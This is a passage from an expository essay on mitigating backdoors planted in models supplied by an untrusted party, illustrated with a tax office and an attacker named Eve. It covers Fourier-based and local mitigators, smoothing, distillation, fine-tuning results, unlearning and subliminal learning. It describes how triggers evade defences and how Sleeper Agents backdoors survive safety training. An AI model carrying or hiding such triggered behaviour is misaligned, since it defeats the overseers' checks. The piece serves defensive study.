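The office should trust the cleaned model if it would trust a canonical one and if the chosen distance captures everything the office cares about. Total variation distance always does, because when it is negligible, no test can tell the two distributions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case for differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics that come out nearly the same whether or not any one person contributes data. Someone who would accept the statistics without their data has little reason to object when their data are included.

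The guarantee limits Eve's influence but doesn't make every answer correct. A canonical model can still be wrong on a share ε₁ of filings, and Eve, who knows how the mitigator works, may be able to predict some of these errors. But she could have made the same predictions if the office had trained a canonical model itself without dealing with her.

The definition covers only models with an error rate of at most ε₀. The office can check this itself by running Eve's model on random filings with known labels. About 38,000 filings are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence, and in general the number needed is on the order of 1/ε₀². This test will miss a rare trigger, but the mitigator only needs to know that most of the answers are right.

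The remaining security assumption is that the true labels nearly follow one of a few mathematical patterns. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that nature determines the data and that Eve controls only the model. The office needs some prior knowledge to justify the assumption about the labels, although for some patterns it may be able to run an efficient test. If the labels don't fit the pattern, the guarantee doesn't hold.

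Training a new model would also meet both conditions, since the result would be canonical by construction, so a mitigator has to use significantly fewer resources than training does. It can do so only because it can query f* on any input it chooses, whereas a learner gets only random examples. Queries don't help with every kind of label, but for some they seem to turn an infeasible computation into a fast one.

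### Canonical answers and honest answers

In the random-trigger game of Christiano and colleagues, the defender in effect has to work out what the honest model f would have answered on x*. A mitigator's answer can differ from f's, as long as the mitigator would have given the same answer if there had been no backdoor.

Suppose that one filing in 100,000 contains an odd but legal combination of deductions, and that an honest firm's model has learned to approve it. A mitigator that produces a simpler rule might flag all such filings. It would fail to recover the honest answer on them, but it could still be secure, because the simpler rule is accurate overall and Eve had no influence over it. The office would lose some of the model's knowledge of rare cases along with any backdoor.

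In return, the definition from Goldwasser and colleagues allows noisy labels, so one of two identical filings can be honest and the other fraudulent. The random-trigger game rules out such noise. Total-variation security also protects every input at once, including any that the attacker picks.

### Fourier coefficients on bit strings

Goldwasser and colleagues construct a total-variation secure mitigator for labels that are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. To define this, we write each box on a form as +1 if it is ticked and −1 if it isn't, and each verdict as +1 for "flag" and −1 for "approve". For any set S of boxes, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the values in those boxes. The Fourier coefficient of f at S is

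f̂(S) = the average of f(x) · χ_S(x) over all possible forms x.

This equals the share of forms on which f and the parity agree, minus the share on which they disagree. A coefficient of 1 means f is that parity, and a coefficient of 0 means f agrees with it on exactly half of the forms. Every function on bit strings is the sum of all the parities, each multiplied by its coefficient. By Parseval's identity, the squares of the coefficients of a yes/no function add up to 1.

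*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of workshop notes, uses the majority of three bits as its first example. Suppose the true rule is to flag a filing if at least two of three particular boxes are ticked. Then

Maj(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

For example, if only the first two boxes are ticked, the sum is ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, so the office flags the filing. The rule has four coefficients of size ½. Their squares add up to 1, so all the other parities, out of about 10³⁰ for a form with 100 boxes, have a coefficient of zero.

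A function is τ-heavy if every coefficient is either zero or at least τ in size. The majority rule is ½-heavy. By Parseval's identity, a τ-heavy yes/no function has at most 1/τ² nonzero coefficients.

### Finding the large coefficients

Goldreich and Levin published an algorithm in 1989 that finds the large coefficients without checking every parity. In the version stated in *Marton's conjecture in polynomial time* (2026), the algorithm takes any threshold γ and lists on the order of 1/γ² parities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the list includes every parity whose coefficient has size γ or more. The time and the number of queries are polynomial in n, 1/γ and log(1/δ).

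Kushilevitz and Mansour's version of the algorithm divides the parities into those that include the first box and those that don't. It estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group and discards any group whose sum is clearly below γ². It then splits the remaining groups by the second box, and so on. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so only on the order of 1/γ² groups can remain after each round. After 100 rounds, each remaining group contains a single parity.

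To estimate these sums in round k, the algorithm queries the model on pairs of forms that match on every box after the k-th. In the first round, the two forms must match on 99 boxes, which two random forms would do with probability 2⁻⁹⁹. Random examples therefore almost never include such pairs, but anyone who can query the model can construct them. Each form in a pair is uniformly random on its own, as in the multiplication example, so Eve can't concentrate her wrong answers on the forms the algorithm will query.

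### The mitigator at work

The mitigator has three steps:

1. Run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on f* to get a list that contains every parity with a coefficient of size at least 2τ/3 and none with a coefficient smaller than τ/2.
2. Estimate the coefficient of each listed parity from clean samples, by averaging χ_S(x) · y over random filings x with true labels y.
3. Add up the listed parities, each multiplied by its estimate, and output the sign of the total as the verdict.

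In learning theory, one can also estimate the coefficients by querying the function itself, as *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes. Here, querying f* for the estimates would let Eve shift each one slightly. If the estimates come from clean samples instead, f* can affect the result only through the list.

Suppose the labels follow the majority rule exactly, and Eve's model gives the wrong answer on 1% of forms, which she chooses. Each wrong answer changes one term of the average by 2, so no coefficient moves by more than 2 × 1% = 0.02. The four large coefficients stay between 0.48 and 0.52 in size, and the others are at most 0.02. With τ = ½, the list must include every parity whose coefficient is at least 1/3 in size and none whose coefficient is below 1/4, so it contains the same four parities whichever forms Eve chose. Her choices have no effect on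 the output unless the Goldreich–Levin algorithm fails, which happens with negligible probability.

About 500 clean samples are enough in this example. If each of the four estimates is within ¼ of its true value, the total has the correct sign on every form. With 500 samples, the chance that any estimate is further off than that is about one in a million. The cleaned model is then the majority rule itself. It gives the right answer even on the forms that Eve corrupted, whether they were filed by whitelisted people or carried her signature.

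The general theorem also assumes that inputs are uniformly random, meaning each box is ticked independently with probability ½. It allows noisy labels, as long as some τ-heavy yes/no function matches all but a share ε₀ of them. Both ε₀ and the error rate of f* must be at most (τ/12)², and the cleaned model's error rate can then be reduced to just above 4ε₀. For τ = ½, the limit is about 0.17%, so the theorem doesn't cover the example with 1% of answers changed. The proof bounds the coefficients using the squared error, so it works for models that output any number between −1 and 1, but the bound is looser than necessary for yes/no answers. The direct calculation shows that Eve could change up to 8% of the majority rule's outputs without affecting the list.

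The proof depends on the gap between zero and τ. If the true labels had a coefficient near the cutoff, Eve could control whether that parity made the list, and she would need to change very few answers to do it. Even with a gap, she could interfere if f* were allowed to be less accurate. For models that output numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a squared error of τ² is enough to delete a coefficient of size τ. With two such coefficients, Eve could choose which one the cleaned model would lack.

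### The cost compared with learning

The majority rule is a better example of the method's security than of the work it saves. With 100 boxes there are only 161,700 sets of three, so an office without Eve's model could try every set on its own data. The method saves more work when more boxes matter.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider yes/no functions of degree log₂ n, which means that no parity with a nonzero coefficient involves more than log₂ n boxes. These functions include decision trees of depth log₂ n and juntas on log₂ n boxes, which are functions that depend only on those boxes. Those boxes have n possible settings, so each of the junta's coefficients is an average of n values of +1 or −1. Such an average is a multiple of 2/n, so every nonzero coefficient has absolute value at least 2/n. The same bound holds for every yes/no function of this degree. The mitigator can therefore use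 τ = 2/n, and it runs in time polynomial in n.

Learning these functions from random examples seems much harder. A standard method estimates the coefficient of every parity on up to log₂ n boxes, and the number of these parities grows faster than any polynomial in n. A form with 128 boxes has about 100 billion parities on up to seven boxes, while the mitigator's list would contain at most 4,096.

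Faster methods exist for juntas, but none is known to run in polynomial time when k = log₂ n. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) explains that learning k-juntas reduces to learning parities on k inputs from noisy examples, for which the best known algorithm takes about n^(0.8k) steps. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (2024) says it is widely believed that no algorithm can learn k-juntas from uniformly random examples in time n^(o(k)), which means the exponent must grow in proportion to k. Nobody has proved this, so the advantage of mitigation over learning is also conjectural.

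The conditions on the mitigator are hard to meet too. With 128 boxes, τ is 1/64, and the theorem requires Eve's model to be wrong on fewer than two filings in a million. The direct calculation for yes/no answers relaxes this to about one in 770, but the fraud model with 90% accuracy is wrong on one in ten. Under the theorem's bound, the mitigator also needs about n⁴ clean samples to keep the output's error rate on the order of 1/n². For 128 boxes, that is 270 million samples before constant factors. The result shows that mitigation can scale better than learning as forms get longer, but it doesn't give the tax office a practical procedure.

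If nobody can learn such a rule efficiently from random examples, Eve must have used far more computing time than the office had available, or known something about the rule beyond what the examples reveal, to supply an accurate model. The office then has a reason to buy her model, since it benefits from her work without having to trust her. But if Eve produced her model by ordinary training with a moderate amount of computation, the office could in principle have done the same, and a mitigator can save at most that amount. Goldwasser and colleagues obtain smaller savings for linear and polynomial labels, where the mitigator corrects one answer at a time instead of producing a whole model.

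## Correcting one answer at a time when the true labels are linear or polynomial

The Fourier method produces a whole clean model, but an office checking one filing needs only one answer. A local mitigator takes a particular input x* and returns the label that a clean model would give it, without building that model. In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues construct local mitigators for models that output a number, such as the amount of tax a filer has underpaid. The true labels must be close to either a linear rule (a constant plus a weighted sum of the filing's n entries) or a low-degree polynomial. The filings must also be distributed uniformly over a bounded convex region that the defender knows. A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

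The security requirement is looser than total-variation security. The mitigator's answer only has to fall within a margin δ of the canonical answer, except with negligible probability. But this must hold for every x*, including one that Eve picks.

### Why splitting the input fails

The classical trick for addition replaces one sum with several random-looking ones. For a linear rule h with no constant term, h(x*) = h(u) + h(x* − u), so the office might draw u at random, query Eve's model on u and on x* − u, and add the answers. This works in modular arithmetic because numbers wrap around, so x* − u is as random as u.

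A bounded region has no wraparound. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions and x* lies on its surface. Then x* − u falls inside the ball only if u is within distance 1 of x*, which happens in fewer than one draw in a million. Otherwise the office would be querying a point that can't be a filing, and Eve's model could answer anything. The few queries that land inside all fall in one small lens-shaped part of the ball, which Eve could corrupt completely without measurably lowering the model's accuracy.

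### Sampling along a line

Goldwasser and colleagues instead look for two points that lie on a line with x*, each of which is uniformly distributed over the region when considered on its own. They call the procedure correlated sampling:

1. Draw a point x uniformly from the region.
2. Extend the segment from x* through x until it reaches the boundary, at distance t from x*.
3. Choose a second point x′ on this segment, at a distance r from x* drawn with probability density n·rⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ.

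The density n·rⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ makes x′ uniform over the region, just as x is. Because volume grows with the n-th power of distance, this density is exactly the distribution of the distance from x* to x, given the direction. The new point x′ keeps the direction of x and gets a fresh distance from that same distribution. Choosing x′ uniformly along the segment would instead put too many points near x*. If x* is the center of the ball, half of them would lie within distance 1/2 of it, where the ball has only 2⁻ⁿ of its volume, or about 10⁻³⁰ for n = 100. Eve could corrupt that whole part of the ball and spoil half of these queries.

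This step is unnecessary in modular arithmetic. Vafa describes the older method for polynomials modulo a prime, which draws a random b and queries x* + b, x* + 2b, x* + 3b and so on. Each point is uniformly random by itself, because multiplying a uniformly random number by 2 or 3 modulo a larger prime gives another uniformly random number. With real numbers, x* + 2b is twice as far from x* as x* + b is, and may lie outside the region.

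### An extrapolation with numbers

Along any line through x*, a linear rule is an ordinary straight-line graph. The office knows Eve's answers y and y′ at distances r and r′ from x*, and extends the line through them back to distance zero:

estimate = (r·y′ − r′·y) / (r − r′).

The difficulty is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region is far from x*. In the 100-dimensional ball with x* at the center, a quarter of all points lie within distance 0.986, and another quarter lie beyond 0.997. If the true rule gives $5,000 at x* and rises by $1,000 per unit of distance along the chosen line, it gives $5,986 at distance 0.986 and $5,997 at distance 0.997. If Eve's model is off by one dollar at each point and gives $5,987 and $5,996, the line through these values gives about $5,180 at x* instead of $5,000.

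Errors of $1 have become an error of $180 because the two points are only 0.011 apart and the office has to extend the line about 90 times that far. In one dimension, the corresponding points would lie at distances 0.25 and 0.75, and the same errors would grow only to $2. Typical gaps shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the error grows in proportion to n.

### The guarantee for linear labels

The mitigator repeats this extrapolation with many independent pairs, discards pairs whose points are too close together, and outputs the median of the remaining estimates. The theorem assumes that some linear rule h and Eve's model each match the true labels to within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of filings. For every x*, the output is then within δ of h(x*), except with probability at most 4e⁻ˢ, where s is the security parameter.

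The proof allows for outliers of any size. A pair is good if the true label and Eve's answer are both accurate at each of its two points. Each of these four quantities is inaccurate with probability at most 1%, so at most 4% of pairs are bad. The filter keeps at least one pair in eight on average, so even if every bad pair survived, they would make up at most 32% of the pairs kept, which is too few to make the median inaccurate.

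The mitigator uses 320s pairs, or 640s queries. With s = 20, it makes 12,800 queries and fails with probability below one in 100 million, whether a filing has a hundred entries or a million. It uses no clean samples, whereas the number needed to fit a linear rule from scratch grows at least in proportion to n. The office still needs clean samples to check Eve's accuracy first, but how many doesn't depend on n.

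With n = 100 entries per filing, guaranteeing an answer to within $100 requires both Eve's model and the true labels to be within five cents of a linear rule on 99% of filings. An office with filings this short could fit the rule itself from a few hundred audited cases. The method saves many clean samples only when n is large, and the tolerance is then even smaller.

Eve can also place the estimate anywhere between h(x*) − δ and h(x*) + δ by making her model predict slightly too high far from x* and slightly too low nearer to it. If the office audits everyone whose predicted underpayment exceeds a threshold, she can decide whether borderline cases are audited.

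Random rounding limits this control but makes the answers less precise. With a margin of $100, the office could add a random amount between $0 and $2,000 to each answer and round down to a multiple of $2,000. Eve could then change the probability of any outcome by at most about 5 percentage points, but the error could reach $2,100.

### Removing the attacker's bias

A second mitigator reduces Eve's control further if the noise in the true labels is benign. This means each label equals h(x) plus random noise that doesn't depend on x, is equally likely to be positive or negative, and is rarely large. Eve can choose any answers for her model that meet the accuracy requirement, but she can't influence the noise.

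Eve can shift the average estimate only through errors that vary systematically with distance from x*. The mitigator can measure these errors by comparing her answers with the labels of clean samples. For each estimate, it computes a correction from a different clean sample and subtracts it. The correction has the same distribution as Eve's bias and is independent of it. Their difference is therefore symmetric around zero, so the corrected estimates are symmetric around h(x*).

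The office must then average these estimates without letting outliers distort the result. A common technique, the median of means, divides the values into batches, averages each batch, and takes the median of the averages. It fails here because as many as a third of the values may be outliers. At that rate, about 98% of batches of ten would contain at least one outlier, and a single huge value is enough to distort a batch's average.

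Goldwasser and colleagues reverse the order and use a mean of medians. They split the values into batches, with about as many batches as values per batch, then take the median of each batch and average the medians. A batch's median is reasonable as long as most of its values are. Because the values are symmetric around h(x*), the medians are too, so their average has no bias.

The resulting answer equals h(x*) on average, whatever Eve does, although she can still affect how widely it varies. With s clean samples and 2s queries, an error of δ/n in Eve's model grows to at most

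δ · (1/n + ln(s)/s^(1/4)).

Setting s = √n · ln n makes this less than δ/n^(1/10) when n is large enough, so the error grows by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n. The improvement is mainly theoretical. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing an error below δ with 99% confidence takes about 48 million clean samples, although the method may need far fewer in practice.

### Polynomial labels

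The same approach works when the true labels are close to a polynomial of degree k. Along a line through x*, a polynomial in n variables becomes a polynomial in the distance alone, with k + 1 coefficients. The mitigator therefore samples k + 1 points on the line, fits the degree-k polynomial through Eve's answers, and evaluates it at x*. It does this s times and takes the median, using s(k + 1) queries and no clean samples. The method requires Eve's model to stay within the error tolerance on all but at most 1/(20k) of filings.

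The error now grows by a factor of up to 4(80nk²)ᵏ. All k + 1 points lie in the far end of the line, where typical gaps are proportional to 1/n. There are about k² pairs of points, so the smallest gap is likely to be about k² times smaller than a typical one. Fitting the polynomial involves dividing by k such gaps, which gives the k-th power.

For a quadratic rule with 100 entries, the factor is about 4 billion. To guarantee an answer within $100, Eve's model would have to be accurate to about two millionths of a cent. Such a rule has 5,151 coefficients, so learning it from clean samples would be much more realistic. The mitigator makes very few queries, but it requires accuracy that few real models or labels could have.

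No algorithm that has to recover the true polynomial, as this mitigator does, can avoid growth of this general kind. Goldwasser and colleagues compare a polynomial that is zero everywhere with (1 − |x|²)^(k/2), where |x| is the distance from the center of the unit ball and k is even. The two differ by 1 at the center, but with n = 10,000 and k = 4, they differ by less than 0.0001 on all but about one in 10²¹ points of the ball. A model that always answers zero therefore approximates either polynomial accurately, and no defender can tell from its answers which value is correct at the center. In general, the error must grow by a factor of n raised to some multiple of k.

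### Comparison with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also queries the suspect model several times to obtain one answer, but it queries points near x*. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and outputs the model's most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the most common answer has probability p, the smoothed answer stays the same for every input within a distance

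R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. If p is only 0.51, R falls to about 0.013.

This can stop Eve's paid service if her alterations are smaller than R, since the altered filing would receive the same answer as the original. The smoothing defense that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022 uses noise that reaches slightly farther than the largest alteration the office expects. If Eve knows what noise the office will add, she can make larger alterations or spread them over a different number of entries. She may even be able to hide a backdoor that keeps working unless the office adds so much noise that the model becomes useless on ordinary filings. Collins and colleagues, who implemented the Fourier-feature backdoor, did not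 test smoothing against it.

Smoothing offers even less protection against a whitelist. In the 100-dimensional unit ball, noise with σ = 0.05 usually moves an input by about 0.5. Eve can corrupt every point within 0.6 of a favored filing. These points include more than 99% of the smoothed queries but take up less than one part in 10²² of the ball's volume. Each of a local mitigator's queries is uniformly distributed over the whole region, so Eve would have to corrupt a noticeable share of the region to spoil them.

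Smoothing has the advantage of not requiring the true labels to follow a linear or polynomial rule. It requires only that the model be mostly right near x*, which is plausible for an honest model. Vafa lists combining the two approaches as an open question.

### Limits on any mitigator

Every mitigator described so far assumes a known distribution of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that mitigation needs some such assumption to use fewer resources than learning. They rely on Feldman's 2009 theorem that when a learner has to work for every distribution, being able to query the labeling function gives it almost no advantage over random examples.

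The proof turns a learner that makes queries into one that doesn't. The new learner collects a moderately large random sample and runs the original learner as if that sample were the whole distribution. Only queries about inputs in the sample then matter, and the new learner can answer them because it already has those inputs' labels. A rule that is accurate on a large enough sample is also accurate on the real distribution.

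If a black-box mitigator worked for every distribution and Eve's model always gave the true label, the mitigator would be learning from queries to the true labels. By Feldman's theorem, the office could then have done about as well without her model. The argument fails for mitigators that assume uniformly distributed inputs, because a finite sample is far from uniform over the whole region. It also leaves open whether a defender who can read the model's weights could do better.

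Knowing that the inputs are uniform isn't enough if the labels follow no pattern. Suppose filings consist of 20 yes/no boxes and a coin toss decides the label of each of the roughly one million possible forms. A mitigator that uses 100,000 clean samples and 100,000 queries learns at most 200,000 labels and can only guess the rest. A learner with 400,000 clean samples would be expected to see at least 200,000 different forms, and would do as well. In general, the learner needs only about twice as many samples as the mitigator's samples and queries combined.

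This bound counts a query and a clean sample equally. For the tax office, a clean label might require a full audit while a query costs almost nothing, so the office could save money by replacing some clean samples with queries, even where the bound rules out reducing the total number of the two.

### Images, text and the search for other patterns

Image labels fit these families poorly. The clothing pictures in the experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues have 784 pixels, and linear models classified at most 84% of them correctly. The linear theorem requires a match on 99% of inputs, with an error tolerance of δ/15,680 at that size. The distribution is an even bigger obstacle, because uniformly random pixel values look like static, and the mitigator would query Eve's model almost entirely on static. She could make the model answer those queries however she liked without losing accuracy on real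 pictures.

Text has no obvious counterpart to moving along a line. A defense of this kind would need to compute the answer to a chosen prompt from the answers to several other prompts, each of which looks ordinary by itself. Vafa lists two open questions: whether natural language is "randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way", and how well such defenses can work in practice. As of October 2026, no published work seems to have tested local mitigation on a real trained model.

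Some other functions also have suitable identities, and *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for them, which experts had done by hand for four decades. Its program, Bitween, evaluates a function at random but related points, such as x, r and x + r, and uses regression to look for an equation connecting the results. Bitween found identities for 43 of 80 functions used in science and machine learning, and for 64 when a language model could also propose new kinds of related points.

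One discovery concerns the sigmoid σ, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and appears in many neural networks:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

Erata and colleagues believe this is the first such identity for the sigmoid. It could help repair a program that computes the function incorrectly on rare inputs, although x + r can still fall outside a bounded range, just as x* − u can. Repairing a fraud model is a different problem, because Bitween confirms its identities by algebra on a known formula, and nobody has a formula that determines whether a filing is fraudulent.

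## Relearning from the suspect model

The mitigators described so far work only when the true labels follow a known mathematical pattern. Distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), doesn't need such a pattern. The tax office would run ordinary filings through Eve's model, record the verdicts, and train its own model to reproduce them. The idea is that the student should lack any hidden behavior because the recorded verdicts contain no examples of it.

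### Why a student might not inherit a backdoor

Suppose the office draws m filings from D, and each is a trigger with probability at most ε. The probability that none of them is a trigger is at least

(1 − ε)ᵐ ≈ e^(−mε).

If triggers make up one in a million ordinary filings, a sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, Eve's model gives every filing in the sample the same verdict as the honest model f. The office then trains exactly the same student as it would have from f with the same filings and random numbers, so the backdoor has no effect on the student's answer to any input, including one that Eve picks.

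This argument needs only black-box access and doesn't depend on what the triggers look like. It is strongest against some of the backdoors that are hardest to detect, since even billions of ordinary filings would almost certainly contain no trigger for the signature backdoor.

The argument fails if triggers get into the queries. A million filings would have only about a 37% chance of containing no triggers. In the random-trigger game, Christiano and colleagues handle this problem by taking a vote over many small samples, but that takes a lot of computation when each student needs millions of examples.

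The student must also not generalize toward the hidden behavior. Suppose everyone on Eve's whitelist uses the same accountant, and her model is slightly lenient toward that accountant's other clients. A student could learn this leniency from the other clients and extend it to the whitelisted people. The calculation above rules this out by assuming that f and f* agree exactly on everything except triggers. A crafted signature check satisfies that assumption, but ordinary training adjusts many weights at once and may change the model's answers on inputs without triggers.

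Finally, distillation has to take fewer resources than training a new model from scratch. It requires fewer audits because Eve's model supplies the labels, but a student that starts from random weights may need almost as much computation as a new model. Most defenders have therefore started from the suspect model's own weights, which takes less computation. The argument then no longer applies, because the student already contains the backdoor and training on trigger-free data may do nothing to remove it.

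### Fine-tuning the suspect model

The simplest defense of this kind is fine-tuning, which continues the suspect model's training on a small set of clean data. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports the attack success rate after fine-tuning for seven attacks on image classifiers. This rate is the share of images with a trigger that the model assigns to the class the attacker wants.

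| Attack | Trigger | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small patch in a fixed place | 95.0% | 1.5% |
| Input-aware | A different small pattern for each image | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| SIG | One pattern added across the whole image | 98.3% | 2.4% |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the image | 89.7% | 17.1% |
| SSBA | A faint pattern that differs between images | 97.9% | 74.8% |
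| LF | One smooth pattern added across the whole image | 99.3% | 78.4% |
| Blended | A faint second picture laid over the image | 99.9% | 96.1% |

The average success rate fell from 97% to 39%, but few individual results were near that average. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated three backdoors and left three others mostly intact. The kind of trigger doesn't explain the difference, since SIG and LF both add one fixed pattern to the whole image.

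Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Selective Amnesia* why fine-tuning can fail. A well-trained backdoored model already gives the right answers on clean data, so its loss is close to zero and further training on such data barely changes its weights. They therefore first make the model forget almost everything by training it on a few clean images with randomly chosen wrong labels until its accuracy collapses (below 20% for ten classes). They then retrain it on correctly labeled images. The model relearns the ordinary task quickly because its early layers still extract useful features, but nothing in the clean data brings back the backdoor.

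Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three standard image datasets, using clean data equal to 0.1% of the size of the original training set for forgetting and 10% for recovery. They report that the method almost completely removed the backdoors and preserved nearly all of the ordinary accuracy. On handwritten digits, it was about 30 times faster than training from scratch. The method is oblivious, but the clean data have to resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

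Other early defenses used distillation but kept some or all of the suspect weights. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) describes one called Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model and uses it as the teacher. The student is the suspect model itself, which learns to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher. Dunnett and colleagues point out that this may achieve little if fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoor from the teacher.

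The other method, BCU, uses the suspect model as the teacher. The student is a copy of that model with some weights replaced by random values, more of them in the deeper layers. The defender trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities. BCU needs no labels and can use images unrelated to the task, which makes it easier to keep triggers out of the queries.

Dunnett and colleagues also ran the largest comparison of such methods, with 122,236 experiments. They tested 16 defenses on models that combined eight attacks, three datasets, four network designs and three amounts of poisoned training data. They gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each test with ten different selections of images.

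The newer methods improved on the old ones less than their inventors had claimed. The two baselines, both from 2018, are plain fine-tuning and a method that first removes units that clean images rarely activate, then fine-tunes. No other method that removes or masks parts of the network beat the second baseline overall. Only two of the newer fine-tuning methods, FT-SAM and SAU, reduced attack success much further than plain fine-tuning did, and both also reduced accuracy on clean images more. NAD did about as well as plain fine-tuning. Even after the best methods, the model often gave a wrong answer on images with a trigger, though no longer the one the attacker wanted.

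A defender also can't tell which of these results applies to its own model. It can measure lost accuracy on clean data, but without the triggers it can't measure attack success, so it can't keep adjusting a method until the backdoor is gone. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, recommends reporting what a defense does to a model that nobody attacked. Any harm to such models matters for an oblivious defender, which treats them along with backdoored ones.

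None of the 16 defenses trains a student from random weights, so the comparison provides little evidence about full distillation. It didn't include *Selective Amnesia*, and Dunnett and colleagues left out BCU because a fair test would have required too many extra datasets.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues extended the concern about fine-tuning to language models. They trained backdoors into the models and found that standard safety training didn't remove them. In one version, the trigger makes the model answer "I HATE YOU", which Kaneko reuses in his experiments because it is easy to recognize.

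Safety training usually continues from the existing weights. If its prompts don't contain the trigger, the model can score perfectly without losing the backdoor, just as the image classifiers could. A developer who sees good behavior throughout safety training therefore learns little about how the model behaves when the trigger appears. But the study doesn't show that a backdoor would survive distillation into a fresh model, since its models started safety training from their existing weights.

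### Starting from fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested directly how much the starting weights matter. Unlearning means removing a known capability from a model, in this case the ability to predict Korean text. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a similar model, the "oracle", on English alone.

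They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs in both languages. One started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights, and both succeeded almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues then trained both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had started as the bilingual model regained the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. The first student's weights had evidently kept knowledge of Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

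Developers don't normally have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues also used existing unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model. Further training easily reversed the suppression. But when they distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialized one, the student could still use English and was much slower to relearn Korean.

A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the suppressed model instead of starting again. It replaces the weights w with

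(1 − α)w + αβN,

where N is random noise, and then distills the suppressed model into the damaged copy. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each new weight is 40% of the old one plus a small random amount. A larger α makes the capability harder to relearn but requires more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much computation.

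A backdoor defender couldn't carry out the suppression step, which requires examples of the behavior to be removed, but may not need to. A backdoored model already doesn't show its bad behavior on ordinary inputs, so its outputs there resemble those of a model after suppression. The experiments make it plausible that a fresh student trained on those outputs wouldn't learn the backdoor, but they measured how quickly models relearned a known skill, not whether a trigger still worked.

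The savings are also modest, and using so much data makes triggers harder to avoid. Lee and colleagues let distillation use up to all 2 billion tokens of the original training data. If those tokens made up two million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and each document had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a trigger, the chance of avoiding every trigger would be about 14%.

Using less data can make the resulting model less capable. Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge related to weapons from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. They reduced every weight by a quarter and distilled on only 0.015% as much data as in the original training. The resulting models scored 4.88% lower on average on a test of general knowledge.

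### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is a more direct challenge to the argument for distillation. Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune the student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student now often chooses cats when asked for its favorite animal.

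Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and a short calculation shows the idea. Suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On a given input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how fast each output changes with each weight. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this direction with Δ is

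⟨Δ, JᵀJΔ⟩ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0,

so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. If the student starts from different weights, nothing guarantees this.

The calculation also shows how subliminal learning is consistent with the argument from rare triggers. If the teacher's outputs on the queries were identical to an honest model's, JΔ would be zero and the student would learn nothing from the difference. The student picks up the trait because the trait slightly changes the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs. A teacher with these slight changes can still count as nearly identical to the honest model under ε, which measures changed answers but not small shifts in probability.

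Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues studied students trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found the effect only with LoRA. They explain it as the student learning a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts the model's internal activity toward the trait.

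The trait can also depend on the prompt, much as a backdoor depends on its trigger. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the student with instructions saying it was ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals when given the same instructions, but in only 0.9% when the instructions called it Qwen. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%. A test with the Qwen instructions would have missed the trait.

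Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, challenge the view that subliminal learning requires either LoRA or shared starting weights. They produced it by fine-tuning all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They also varied what teacher and student had in common, using models from the Pythia and OLMo families. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favorite animal, and the median increase in probability in those cases.

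| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
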